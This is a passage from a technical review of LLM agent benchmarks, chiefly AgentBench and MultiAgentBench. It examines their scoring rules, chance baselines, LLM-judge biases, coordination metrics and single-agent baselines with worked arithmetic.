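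The maximum score depends on which models were in the first test, and 19 of the 27 were open models, most of them weak. If Liu and colleagues had set the averages using only the eight commercial models, a perfect model would get 4.75 instead of 10.1, and the puzzles would still supply 31% of that score. Fixed weights have the advantage that a model's score doesn't change when others join the list, but they also keep the puzzles weighted as exceptionally hard, even if later models find them easy.

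### How the runs ended

Liu and colleagues also recorded why each run stopped. The table gives the results averaged over all models. It leaves out runs that grew too long for the model to process, which made up at most 3.5% of runs in any environment.

| Environment | Ended normally | Wrong format | Invalid action | Hit the turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
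| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Household | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

A run can end normally and still fail. In the operating system tasks, 75% of runs ended normally but the average score was 10.8%, so most of the runs that ended normally gave a wrong result. In the household tasks, 13.1% of runs ended normally and the average score was 13.0%, because a run there ends normally only when the agent has reached its goal.

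The last column also includes runs that stopped because the model kept repeating itself. Across all environments, more than 90% of the runs in this column contained two nearly identical responses within ten turns of each other. The runs that hit the limit lasted 25.5 turns on average, against about 8 for those that ended normally. The 82.5% for the puzzles mainly shows that the models rarely solved one, since the rules forbid the agent to give up and the game ends early only when it has guessed most of the story. The models still got credit for the key points they had found before the run ended.

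In the card game, nearly half of the runs ended because the model failed to send a legal move. It had five attempts to respond in the right format and lost the game if all five failed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long rules confused some models. Games lost this way are weak evidence of whether a model could plan a battle, so a low score may reflect poor strategy or just trouble with the format.

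The rules on formatting also differ between environments. In the database tasks, a single malformed response ends the run. GPT-4 once failed because it wrote a general explanation of how to update a table and left out the required "Action" label. This strictness may help explain why GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on the database, by 36.7 to 32.0. GPT-3.5's lead came entirely from updates, where it succeeded 66% of the time and GPT-4 only 32%. When Claude 2 reworded a small batch of the instructions, GPT-4's success with updates rose to 66% and GPT-3.5's to 92%. No run in the household tasks counts as a format failure, possibly because AgentBench replaces unusable responses with similar valid ones.

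*MINDGAMES* (2026), a study of live contests between language models, found the same problem. Some of its games end when a player makes an invalid move, while in others the software corrects the move or asks for another, so a win means different things in different games. In one game, no model forfeited, partly because the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate".

AgentBench is meant to test several abilities, including following instructions, so it is reasonable for format errors to lower the score. But the overall score doesn't separate these errors from reasoning failures, and a model could improve considerably on the database or card game tasks just by learning to respond in the required format.

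### The 2023 results

GPT-4 came first in six of the eight environments. GPT-3.5 did better in the other two, the database and web shopping. Claude 2 had the second-highest overall score at 2.49, followed by the original Claude with 2.44 and GPT-3.5 with 2.32. Claude 2's lead over the original was small partly because it scored zero in web browsing, where the original got 25. The eight commercial models averaged 2.15 and the 19 open ones 0.51. The best open model, CodeLlama-34b, reached 0.96, slightly below the average of all 27 models. Larger models didn't always score much higher. Llama 2 got 0.78 with 70 billion parameters and 0.77 with 13 billion.

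The conference version of the paper added Claude 3 Opus, which scored 3.11, and the Chinese model GLM-4, which scored 2.89, both calculated with the original weights. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and Liu and colleagues adjusted some task settings in a later release of the benchmark.

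## Collaboration and competition: how MultiAgentBench builds and scores group tasks

In MultiAgentBench's database scenario, five agents investigate the same slow database. Each looks into a different possible cause, and the team then submits a joint answer. AgentBench's database tasks use a single agent, which answers a question or changes a table.

This is a shared-goal task because all five agents want the same outcome, a correct diagnosis. In a conflicting-goal task, at least two agents prefer different outcomes, as when a buyer wants a low price and a seller a high one. The conflict can be partial, since a buyer and a seller may both prefer a deal to no deal. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) accordingly describes MultiAgentBench's bargaining as non-zero-sum. In Werewolf, the conflict is total because exactly one side wins.

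A single score can describe a team whose members share a goal, but when goals conflict, the benchmark's designers must decide whose result counts. MultiAgentBench averages the buyers' and sellers' scores in bargaining, and in Werewolf it scores only the villagers, who win or lose together. It scores coordination separately from the task result.

### MARBLE, the software that runs the agents

A program called MARBLE (Multi-agent cooRdination Backbone with LLM Engine) runs all six scenarios. It first reads the task, a profile of each agent and a list of relationships between the agents, and turns these into a graph G = (A, E), where A is the set of agents and E the set of links. Each link has the form (agent 1, relationship, agent 2), where the relationship is, for example, "collaborates", "supervises" or "negotiates". Two agents can communicate only if a link connects them.

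MARBLE distinguishes planners, which divide up the work, from actors, which carry it out. A team may have one central planner, a hierarchy of planners, or actors that plan among themselves. In their main comparison of models, Zhu and colleagues used actors that talk to each other directly.

The agents act through tool calls. In each scenario, MARBLE gives them a list of functions, such as "place a block" or "offer a price", and the model has to name one and fill in its details. Two equations describe a step:

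action = π(previous state, shared memory, own memory)

next observation = Env(action)

Here π is how the agent chooses, and Env is the environment's response. The shared memory holds common knowledge and group decisions, and each agent's own memory holds what it has seen and done. An agent's short-term memory drops its oldest entries first. Its long-term memory has no size limit, and MARBLE searches it for relevant entries when building the next prompt. An AgentBench agent, by contrast, loses its oldest turns when the record gets too long.

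The table shows what the agents do in each scenario and who or what sets the task score.

| Scenario | Agents | Result | Basis of the task score | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | Builders (three appear in a sample transcript) | A structure made of blocks | Share of blocks that are correct | Rules |
| Database | Five, each checking one cause | Two suspected causes | Whether the true cause is one of the two | Rules |
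| Werewolf | Nine players | A day of play or a full game | Tasks completed in a day, and games won | Rules |
| Research | Five, with profiles based on real authors | A research proposal | Innovation, safety and feasibility | LLM judge |
| Coding | Three programmers | A working program | Instructions followed, working code, consistency and quality | LLM judge |
| Bargaining | Two buyers and two sellers | A negotiation | Strategy, progress and interaction | LLM judge |

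### Building in Minecraft

The Minecraft agents get a description with the type, position and orientation of every block in a structure. Zhu and colleagues took the 100 structures from an earlier project, VillagerAgent, and kept 11 of its more than 40 tools. These let an agent walk to a position, take items from a chest, place a block or hand an item to a teammate. Building is also simpler than in the normal game because a container near the starting point holds all the necessary blocks and the agents cannot wander far.

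The score is a hit rate:

hit rate = correct blocks ÷ blocks in the plan × 100%

If the plan has 20 blocks and the team places five of them with the right type, position and orientation, the hit rate is 25%. Extra blocks don't lower the hit rate, so a team loses no points for leaving its scaffolding standing.

Teams scored lower on larger structures, whichever of the five models they used. But Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest score, 0.21, because fewer than half of its tool calls could run, compared with about 80% for the other two Llama models and almost 100% for the two GPT models. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how well it can plan a building or work in a team. Illegal moves caused the same problem in AgentBench's card game.

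The paper gives teams a limit of 20 turns but also states that a test stops after the tenth. One printed transcript covers 20 rounds, which suggests that 20 is right. In it, two agents tell each other four times in a row to head to the chest for sandstone, and no agent sends a message in the last 15 rounds. The limit may affect scores considerably. When Zhu and colleagues varied it for GPT-4o mini, the task score rose between one and seven rounds, dropped sharply at ten and recovered at 20. They used only ten structures, so the drop could be due to chance.

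### Diagnosing a database, and what guessing would earn

The database scenario uses PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. MARBLE first runs ordinary queries, then adds harmful ones that slow the database down for one of five reasons:

- reading very large amounts of data
- inserting very large amounts of data
- lock contention, in which many operations wait for access to the same data
- redundant indexes, which are lookup structures that the database has to maintain for no benefit
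- too much vacuuming, PostgreSQL's process for clearing out old data

The planner assigns each of the five agents one possible cause to investigate. The agents can query PostgreSQL's records of locks and slow queries, but they have to write the queries and interpret the results themselves. The team may then name two causes and gets full credit if either is correct.

Zhu and colleagues allow two answers because the symptoms overlap. For example, a database must receive a lot of data before anyone can read a lot of it. Since 100 threads run the harmful queries at once, lock contention can also appear whatever the intended cause.

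The second guess makes the task much easier to pass by luck. A team that picks two different causes at random misses with the first guess four times out of five, and then misses with the second three times out of four:

chance of success = 1 − (4/5 × 3/4) = 2/5 = 40%

A team that always names the same two causes would also score 40% if all five causes are equally common.

The test set has 50 samples according to the appendix, which fits the ten simulated databases (a shop, a hospital, a music service and so on) with five causes each. For random guessing, the standard error, which is the typical amount by which a score differs from its expected value by luck, is then:

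√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points

| Model | Database score | Difference from 40 | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.0 | +13.0 | +1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.0 | +5.0 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | +5.0 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0 | −6.0 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5 | −11.5 | −1.7 |

Researchers usually look for a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out luck, and none of the five scores is that far from the score expected from guessing. Their average is 41.1, almost exactly the guessing score. The scenario therefore doesn't show that any of the teams could diagnose a database, and the ranking of the models may be mostly noise.

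The sample size is somewhat uncertain, however. Fifty samples scored all-or-nothing could only produce even percentages, not 28.5, 45 or 53. The 100 cases given in the paper's main text would explain 45 and 53 but not 28.5. All five scores would fit 200 trials, for example four runs of the 50 samples, which would mean Llama-3.3-70B got 57 right to score 28.5.

Those 200 trials are repeated runs of the same 50 samples, so they are not independent. If they were, the standard error would fall to about 3.5 points, making Llama-3.1-70B clearly better than guessing and Llama-3.3-70B clearly worse. A model could score below chance if it was repeatedly misled by the same symptoms. The true uncertainty would be larger than 3.5 points, and even the best team was only 13 points above chance.

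Stronger models can do the task. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran seven agent benchmarks on common software. (Its first author is Pengyu Zhu, while Kunlun Zhu led MultiAgentBench.) Four newer models scored between 80.7 and 99.3 on the database scenario, but these models had more help because each agent had a ready-made tool for diagnosing its assigned cause.

### Werewolf: one day and a whole game

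*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* reports that Werewolf has nine players. In the complete game that Zhu and colleagues describe, three werewolves, whose identities are hidden, play against six players on the village side. Three of the six have special powers. Each night, the guard protects one player and the seer learns whether one player is a werewolf. The witch has one antidote and one poison for the whole game. The werewolves choose a victim each night, and during the day everyone discusses and votes to banish a suspect.

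All messages pass through the game software, so players cannot talk in secret unless the rules allow it. The tested model plays the village side, and GPT-4o always plays the werewolves. Zhu and colleagues score the villagers' results because they think villagers need teamwork to win, while werewolves can do well alone.

The task score combines two tests. The first starts from a saved game and runs for one day and night, during which the villagers can earn points for these tasks:

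| Task | Points |
|---|---|
| The seer is still alive at the end | 1 |
| The players vote out a werewolf | 2 |
| The witch saves a villager with the antidote | 2, or 3 if the villager has a special role |
| The witch poisons a werewolf | 2 |

The witch can use only one potion per night, so Zhu and colleagues set the maximum at 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 points. If the seer survives and the players vote out a werewolf but the witch does nothing, the villagers get 3 of 5 points, or 60%. The maximum doesn't include the extra point for saving a special role, so a perfect day could earn 6 out of 5 unless the software caps the score.

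The second test starts after the first night and runs to the end of the game. It measures how often the villagers win. The task score is the average of the two percentages. For Llama-3.3-70B:

(37.54 + 35.11) ÷ 2 = 36.33

| Model playing the villagers | One-day tasks completed | Full games won | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.54% | 35.11% | 36.33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 36.41% | 3.23% | 19.82 |
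| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.17% | 9.20% | 15.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.03% | 3.09% | 14.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.12% | 1.15% | 12.64 |

The one-day tasks and full games can give very different results. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B did almost equally well on the one-day tasks, but Llama-3.3-70B won about eleven times as many full games. GPT-3.5 won nearly three times as often as Llama-3.1-70B, but has a lower task score because it completed fewer of the one-day tasks.

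The win rates also seem to leave out some games. There were 100 saved games to start from, so each win rate should be a whole percentage, but the published figures fit 33 wins in 94 games for Llama-3.3-70B and 1 win in 87 for Llama-3.1-8B.

When GPT-4o played both sides in this setup, the villagers won 24.7% of the time, so they can't realistically be expected to win half their games. In one of those games, the seer identified a werewolf on the first night but kept it secret for fear of becoming a target. The werewolves attacked the seer anyway, and the witch kept the antidote for later.

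Llama-3.3-70B's villagers won a game that had started worse. They lost the guard on the first night, but the witch revealed his role and became sheriff, which gave him one and a half votes instead of one. When the werewolves killed him, he passed the position to the seer, who had shared her findings and won the others' trust. She later passed it to the last surviving villager, who used the extra half vote to banish the last werewolf.

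### Research, coding and bargaining: results that a model rates

In the other three scenarios, an LLM judge rates the results from 1 to 5. Multiplying the rating by 20 gives the task score, so the lowest possible score is 20 in these scenarios and zero in the others.

**Research.** The team must propose a new research idea. Zhu and colleagues chose 100 papers on machine learning and AI and gave each agent the profile of one of a paper's authors, based on that person's earlier work. The agents can search for related papers, recent papers and an author's publications. They read the original paper's introduction and answer five questions: what the problem is, why it matters, why it is hard, why nobody has solved it, and how the team would approach it. The introduction often reveals much of the finished research, so the team does not start from an open problem. In the printed example, it describes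 both parts of a new image model and reports that the model outperformed others.

The judge rates the proposal for innovation, safety and feasibility. Safety means the absence of ethical, legal or safety concerns, so an unoriginal but harmless idea should score well on it. Assuming the task score is a plain average, a proposal with 5 for safety and a middling 3 for both innovation and feasibility gets 73 out of 100.

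The judge's instructions include a sample answer with ratings of 4, 5 and 3, which average to a score of 80. Four of the five models scored between 80.0 and 84.1. This may be a coincidence, or the sample may have pulled the judge's ratings towards it.

The judge may also receive only part of the work. *MASEval* (2026) is a software package for evaluating multi-agent systems that includes a corrected copy of MARBLE. According to its documentation, MARBLE cuts each agent's result to 1,000 characters and has a language model summarize what remains before it goes to the judge. The sample proposal that Zhu and colleagues print is more than twice that long, and the cut would fall in the answer to the third question, before the team has described its approach.

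In the coding tasks, three agents write a program together. Zhu and colleagues took the tasks from an existing collection of software descriptions and had Llama-3-70B rewrite them to require teamwork, for instance by making one part of the program depend on another. The agents have tools for writing, running, testing, debugging and reviewing code. According to *UniACE*, one agent builds the initial framework, another fills the gaps, and the third optimizes and debugs.

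The paper's main text and appendix disagree on whether rules or ratings decide the coding score, but later papers that use the benchmark have an LLM judge score coding. *UniACE* keeps each benchmark's original scoring criteria and has the judge compare the program with a reference solution. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) follows the original protocol and uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the coding results. The main text therefore appears to be wrong, and rules appear to set the task score in three scenarios rather than four.

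A program must reach 3 points by meeting the basic requirements before it can earn bonus points for flawless or innovative work. The five models' average ratings were between 2.8 and 3.3, close to that threshold. The appendix also describes 1 point as "satisfactory", which seems inconsistent with requiring 3 points before any bonus.

In the bargaining task, two buyers and two sellers negotiate over a product. The 100 products come from Amazon listings and cost $5.80 to $149.99. Each agent has a personality, a negotiating style (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and priorities, such as fast delivery for a buyer or clearing stock for a seller. The agents can make, accept or reject an offer, share information, ask about the other side's intentions, or end the negotiation.

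The judge rates three things:

- whether the agents used well-reasoned strategies that fit their goals
- whether they made progress towards an agreement, and whether the outcome is balanced or realistic
- whether they dealt with each other constructively and responded to each other's moves

None of these measures the price. In one task, a buyer with an initial budget of $12 bargains for a birthday banner listed at $14.99. A buyer who haggles bluntly and gets the banner for $12 makes a better deal than one who has a long, friendly discussion and pays $14.99, but the second could easily score higher for interaction. The preference for a balanced outcome may even count against an agent that gets everything it wanted. Sotopia's judge also rates a negotiation without a fixed formula, but its goal completion score at least reflects whether the antique chair's buyer got close to $80.

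In MultiAgentBench's negotiation task, all five models scored higher as sellers than as buyers. GPT-4o mini, for example, got 3.869 as a seller and 3.578 as a buyer, for an average of 3.72 and a task score of 74.47. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models negotiate better as sellers, and suggest that it may be easier to justify a high price than to argue it down. But the judge rates arguments, so the scores can't show that sellers got better deals. Sellers may score higher just because they have more to say about a product.

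Details can also go wrong before a judge rates them. The summary of the banner negotiation labels Agent 1 a buyer but describes it offering a 10% discount and a bundle for $20, as a seller would. Either the summary gives the wrong role or the agent acted out of role.

### The 2025 task scores

The table gives the task scores from the March 2025 version of the paper. The averages and ranges are calculated from them.

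| Model | Research | Minecraft | Database | Coding | Bargaining | Werewolf | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.13 | 33.60 | 45.00 | 65.10 | 74.47 | 14.06 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.80 | 0.21 | 53.00 | 62.10 | 72.13 | 19.82 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.00 | 9.15 | 28.50 | 56.60 | 73.15 | 36.33 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.87 | 6.12 | 34.00 | 59.90 | 72.81 | 12.64 | 44.4 |
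| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.20 | 5.05 | 45.00 | 55.50 | 71.67 | 15.69 | 43.9 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | 13.9 | 33.4 | 24.5 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 23.7 | 8.9 |

The scores all run up to 100, but they are not on a common scale. A team that produced nothing useful would still get 20 in research, coding and bargaining, and about 40 in the database scenario if it guessed. With zeros in Minecraft and Werewolf, it would average almost 17 across the six scenarios. A score of 45 is therefore poor in coding and close to guessing in the database scenario, but higher than any tested model scored in Werewolf.

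Models also differ much more in the scenarios with rule-based scores, where the gap between best and worst is 24 to 33 points, than in the judged scenarios, where it is 3 to 14 points. Bargaining has the smallest gap, and Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly above the much larger Llama-3.1-70B there. The judge may be poor at telling good negotiators from bad ones, or the models may have been about equally good.

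Because of these differences, Minecraft and Werewolf affect the average far more than bargaining does. GPT-4o mini came first in research, Minecraft, coding and bargaining, and has the highest average. But its lead depends on Minecraft, where it scored 24 points more than the next model. Without Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B would lead by 57.6 to 56.6. More than half of Llama-3.1-70B's tool calls in Minecraft failed to run.

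In the abstract of the March version of MultiAgentBench, Zhu and colleagues listed GPT-4o mini's highest average score as one of the main findings. They left out this result and a finding about which team structure worked best for research from the abstract of the version published at the Vienna conference that July.

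## Coordination: whether a score can separate teamwork from ability

MultiAgentBench reports a coordination score (CS) as well as a task score because a team's result doesn't show how the team worked. One agent might write a whole program while the others exchange messages about it. Another team might divide the work sensibly and still fail because its model writes bad code. The coordination score is useful only if it distinguishes these cases.

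### What coordination is

Coordination is how agents divide and order their work, keep the right agents informed, and combine the pieces into one result. Task success is whether the job got done, and individual ability is what one copy of the model can do alone. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides organizing a team into five decisions: when to bring in another agent, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. MultiAgentBench's coordination score mainly covers assigning work and communicating.

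*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines coordination as a set of rules, such as who may message whom, who decides, and what happens when an agent fails. These rules are separate from the agents. A researcher can therefore keep the model and its instructions the same, change only the rules, and see what coordination contributes.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) runs a test of this kind with an old puzzle from computer science. Five agents sit around a table with five forks between them, and each needs both neighboring forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of episodes under the default rules. It still deadlocked in 86.7% when the agents could exchange one round of messages before each move, but with three rounds it never deadlocked in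 20 episodes. An agent that picked legal moves at random deadlocked in only 13.3% of episodes, less than any of the five language models, although GPT-5.2's rate of 25% is too close to the random agent's to count as worse. The result of a coordination test therefore depends heavily on the rules as well as on the model.

General ability doesn't seem to determine how well models work together either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) had ten copies of the same model work together and found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general capability and its group's result. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50%. With only eight models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that being good at individual tasks is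 not enough for a group to make progress in an open-ended game world, where current agents earned only about 6% of the normalized maximum.

### From a coordination score to good teamwork

MultiAgentBench's judge rates communication and planning from 1 to 5, and the coordination score is their average, multiplied by 20:

CS = 20 × (communication + planning) ÷ 2

A team rated 4 for communication and 3 for planning scores (4 + 3) ÷ 2 × 20 = 70. If the agents send no messages, the communication rating is 0, so a team that divides the work perfectly without needing to talk would score (0 + 5) ÷ 2 × 20 = 50, the same as a team that talks and plans rather poorly.

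A high score is good evidence of valuable teamwork only if four premises hold:

1. The judge's ratings depend on how the agents work together, rather than on the result or on how well their messages read.
2. Among teams of equal ability, those with better ratings get better results.
3. The team achieves something that one agent with the whole task would not.
4. The differences between teams are larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same team.

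### Does the judge rate teamwork?

The judge's instructions mix teamwork with task success. The judge scores communication on whether messages were clear, fitted each agent's profile and relationships, and helped the task progress. It is also given the task results. It scores planning on whether roles and workloads were clear and sensible, and on whether the plan led to progress. A team with a better model could therefore get a higher coordination score just because its work went better.

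In Minecraft, the opposite seems to have happened. Llama-3.1-70B, held back by its failed tool calls, had the lowest task score of the five models (0.21) but the highest coordination score (75.0). Zhu and colleagues conclude that coordination can't make up for a model's inability to carry out the task. On that reading, the coordination score was accurate, because the team was well organized even though its members couldn't place blocks. But good coordination also includes noticing that a teammate's actions keep failing and changing the plan. A team that builds almost nothing in 20 rounds has presumably not done that, so the judge may have rewarded plans that only sounded good. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

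The paper's examples show how hard it is to recognize good communication. Zhu and colleagues print a conversation between two research agents as a good case and praise the agents' insight in the caption, but the overview above it describes agents that repeat themselves and one that talks only to itself. The mismatch is probably a copying error, though the conversation does contain a lot of repetition.

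The ratings also depend on the role an agent plays. In bargaining, the judge gave Llama-3.1-70B 4.18 for communication as a seller and 3.03 as a buyer. That 1.15-point gap is about five times the gap between the best and worst models' overall coordination ratings in that scenario (3.71 and 3.48). Buyers and sellers are not a team, so a high score there is closer to a measure of negotiating skill than of teamwork. Zhu and colleagues compared the judge with human raters only in Werewolf.

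### Do better-rated teams get better results?

In the caption of their main results, Zhu and colleagues call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score because one model leads on both in three scenarios. In their scores, one model leads on both in only two of the six scenarios, bargaining and Werewolf. The last column below, calculated from their scores, compares the order of the five models on the two measures. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the exact reverse, and 0 no relation.

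| Scenario | Highest task score | Highest coordination score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | GPT-4o mini (84.13) | Llama-3.3-70B (72.00) | −0.6 |
| Minecraft | GPT-4o mini (33.60) | Llama-3.1-70B (75.00) | −0.5 |
| Database | Llama-3.1-70B (53.00) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (60.89) | −0.1 |
| Coding | GPT-4o mini (65.10) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (76.20) | −1.0 |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o mini (74.47) | GPT-4o mini (74.20) | 0.3 |
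| Werewolf | Llama-3.3-70B (36.33) | Llama-3.3-70B (76.30) | 0.9 |

The correlation between coordination and task scores is negative in all four scenarios with a shared goal, where teamwork should matter most. In coding, ranking the models by coordination score exactly reverses their ranking by program quality. But there are only five models, and two unrelated rankings of five would be exact opposites once in 120 times, so the chance of seeing this at least once in six scenarios is about 5%. Task scores in the database scenario are close to what guessing would earn, so they should correlate little with anything. The high correlation in Werewolf makes sense because the villagers win mostly by talking and voting.

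These numbers don't prove that the coordination score is wrong. If ability matters far more than teamwork, even a perfect measure of teamwork could be unrelated to the results of five models of different ability. Zhu and colleagues say in their main text that the model's own capabilities are the main driver of success. But with a low correlation, the task scores can't confirm that the coordination score measures teamwork. Keeping the model the same and changing how the team works would give better evidence.

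### Changing the team and keeping the task

Zhu and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind. In the research scenario, they compared a single central planner (star), a hierarchy of planners (tree), agents that talk to each other directly (graph) and agents that each pass their decision on to the next (chain). The graph used the fewest tokens and had the best task score, though the star's was similar. The tree used many tokens and had the lowest task and coordination scores. This is some evidence for the coordination score, since it was lowest where the task score was lowest. But a language model judged both scores, so both could reflect the same preferences.

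MultiAgentBench also compared four ways of planning in the star structure: a plain instruction, step-by-step reasoning, a group discussion, and "cognitive self-evolving planning". In the last, the planner writes down what it expects from each task, compares this with what happened, and uses the difference in the next round. This method had the best coordination score and nearly matched step-by-step reasoning on the task. According to the abstract, it raised the rate of milestones achieved by 3%. Group discussion did worst on every measure, possibly because too many agents took part in the planning.

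The Minecraft experiment on the number of rounds is harder to interpret because MultiAgentBench reports both that GPT-4o mini's coordination score dropped sharply at ten rounds and that it hardly changed after seven. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long interactions may lead to conflicting instructions, but ten structures are too few to show that.

### Milestones and the arithmetic of team size

The milestone KPI (key performance indicator) turns the language model's log of milestones and contributors into a single number. With N agents, M milestones, and n_j milestones credited to agent j, the formula is:

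KPI = (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_N) ÷ (N × M)

Suppose a team reaches all ten of its milestones and the model credits two agents for each. The credits add up to 20, so the KPI depends only on the size of the team:

| Agents | Calculation | KPI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 ÷ 30 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 20 ÷ 50 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 20 ÷ 70 | 0.29 |

In MultiAgentBench's research scenario, the scoring instructions limit credit for each milestone to the top two or three contributors, even if more agents helped. The KPI therefore can't exceed 0.60 for a team of five or 0.43 for a team of seven. A team can also score higher than another of the same size while achieving less. Five agents who reach seven of ten milestones, with three agents credited for each, get 21 ÷ 50 = 0.42, while five who reach all ten, with two credited for each, get 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40.

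Zhu and colleagues tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 20 research papers and found that the KPI fell as teams grew. They attribute the fall to the difficulty of working in a larger group, but at least part of it probably comes from how the KPI is calculated, especially since the task score rose gradually over the same range.

The coordination score has the opposite problem. It improved markedly from one agent to three, but much of that improvement may come from having another agent to message. A single agent has nobody to talk to, so its communication rating should be zero and its coordination score can't exceed 50 (unless the judge counts messages that an agent sends to itself).

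*CoCoBench* (2026) instead computes coordination scores from what the agents did. It separately scores how well they divide up tasks, do steps in the right order, avoid conflicts over shared resources, and hand things over. Across 897 runs by a GPT-5.6 model, the four scores largely measured different things. If coordination consists of several separate skills, a single average of communication and planning cannot show which one a team lacks.

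### What one agent can do alone

A solo baseline is the result one agent gets doing the whole task alone. Without one, nobody can tell whether teamwork affected a team's result. The only solo baseline in MultiAgentBench's paper is the one-agent setting in its research experiment.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *TeamBench* around this comparison. Each team has three roles. The Planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the files. The Executor edits the files and runs commands but sees only a short brief. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's logs, then approves or rejects the work. In MultiAgentBench, prompts assign the roles, so an agent can ignore its role and do a teammate's job. In TeamBench, each role runs in its own container and can access only certain files, so the agents have to pass information to one another. A fixed program grades the result.

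Kim and colleagues also ran the tasks with a single agent that had full access (Solo) and with one that saw only the brief (Restricted). They use the two to calculate a Teamwork Necessity Index (TNI):

TNI = (team − Restricted) ÷ (Solo − Restricted)

A TNI of 0 means the team did no better than one agent without the full requirements (Restricted), and 1 means it did as well as one agent that had them (Solo). The formula divides by the gap between the Solo and Restricted scores, or by 0.05 if the gap is smaller, and the summary leaves out tasks with a gap below 0.05. In one task, a project in three programming languages fails to build, and only the requirements state which file layout is right. Restricted scored 0.10, Solo 0.45 and the team 1.00. The formula gives 0.90 ÷ 0.35 = 2.57, though the paper prints 2.00. Only a TNI above 1 shows that a team beat one agent with the same information.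 A lower value shows how well the team made up for a handicap that the benchmark imposed.

On 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash, teams beat Solo by 0.5 points out of 100 on average, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.20). When Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks by Solo's score, teams gained 15.7 points on the hardest fifth and 8.8 on the next, but lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points on each of the other three. They conclude that teams help when a single agent struggles and hurt when it already does well. In one Django bug fix, the Verifier asked for an extra safeguard, and the Executor broke a test while adding it.

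Part of this pattern would probably appear without any teamwork. A team cannot score below Solo on a task where Solo scored zero, and it has little room to improve where Solo scored nearly full marks. A second Solo run would also tend to do better on the tasks where the first was unlucky and worse where it was lucky. Kim and colleagues tested three other explanations but not this one. Sorting the tasks by one set of Solo runs and comparing the teams with another set would help separate the effect of teamwork from these other effects.

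Their results for other models show another problem with the baseline. The table shows what percentage of 90 tasks each model passed, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

| Model | Solo | Restricted | Full team | Team minus Solo | Team minus Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 37.8 | +2.2 | +4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 | +20.0 | 0.0 |
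| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 31.1 | 28.9 | +16.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 35.6 | 27.8 | +15.6 | −7.8 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 13.3 | 18.9 | 25.6 | +12.2 | +6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3 | 23.3 | 28.9 | −4.4 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.8 | 25.6 | 22.2 | −5.6 | −3.3 |

Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 15 to 20 points higher in a team than in Solo. But a single agent with less information than Solo did as well as the team or better, so for these three models the gain seems to come more from a weak baseline than from teamwork. The long requirements may have used up too many of Solo's limited turns. Solo agents also often failed to write the final sign-off file, but Kim and colleagues count those runs as passes if nothing else was wrong.

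In a smaller test of 28 tasks, Gemini-3 Flash scored 0.704 alone and 0.754 in a team. Stronger prompts didn't raise the solo score, which was 0.640 when the agent was told to plan first and 0.698 when its work was split into two phases.

A fair single-agent baseline should also have as much computing as the team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both the same budget of thinking tokens and found that one agent matched or beat five kinds of team, unless something impaired its use of the information in its prompt. *PACE* (2026) pooled hundreds of comparisons from many studies. Teams trailed one agent making a single pass by 0.032 on average and beat it in 37% of 358 comparisons. They trailed one agent allowed several attempts by 0.051 and beat it in 24% of 360. One study supplies 180 of the comparisons, but the agent allowed several attempts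 still leads when that study is removed. *PACE* also describes gains for teams on financial research that agents can split up, and losses on software and planning tasks with dependent steps. MultiAgentBench has tasks of both kinds. Its database agents each check a separate cause, while its coding tasks deliberately make parts of a program depend on each other.

### Approval inside the team

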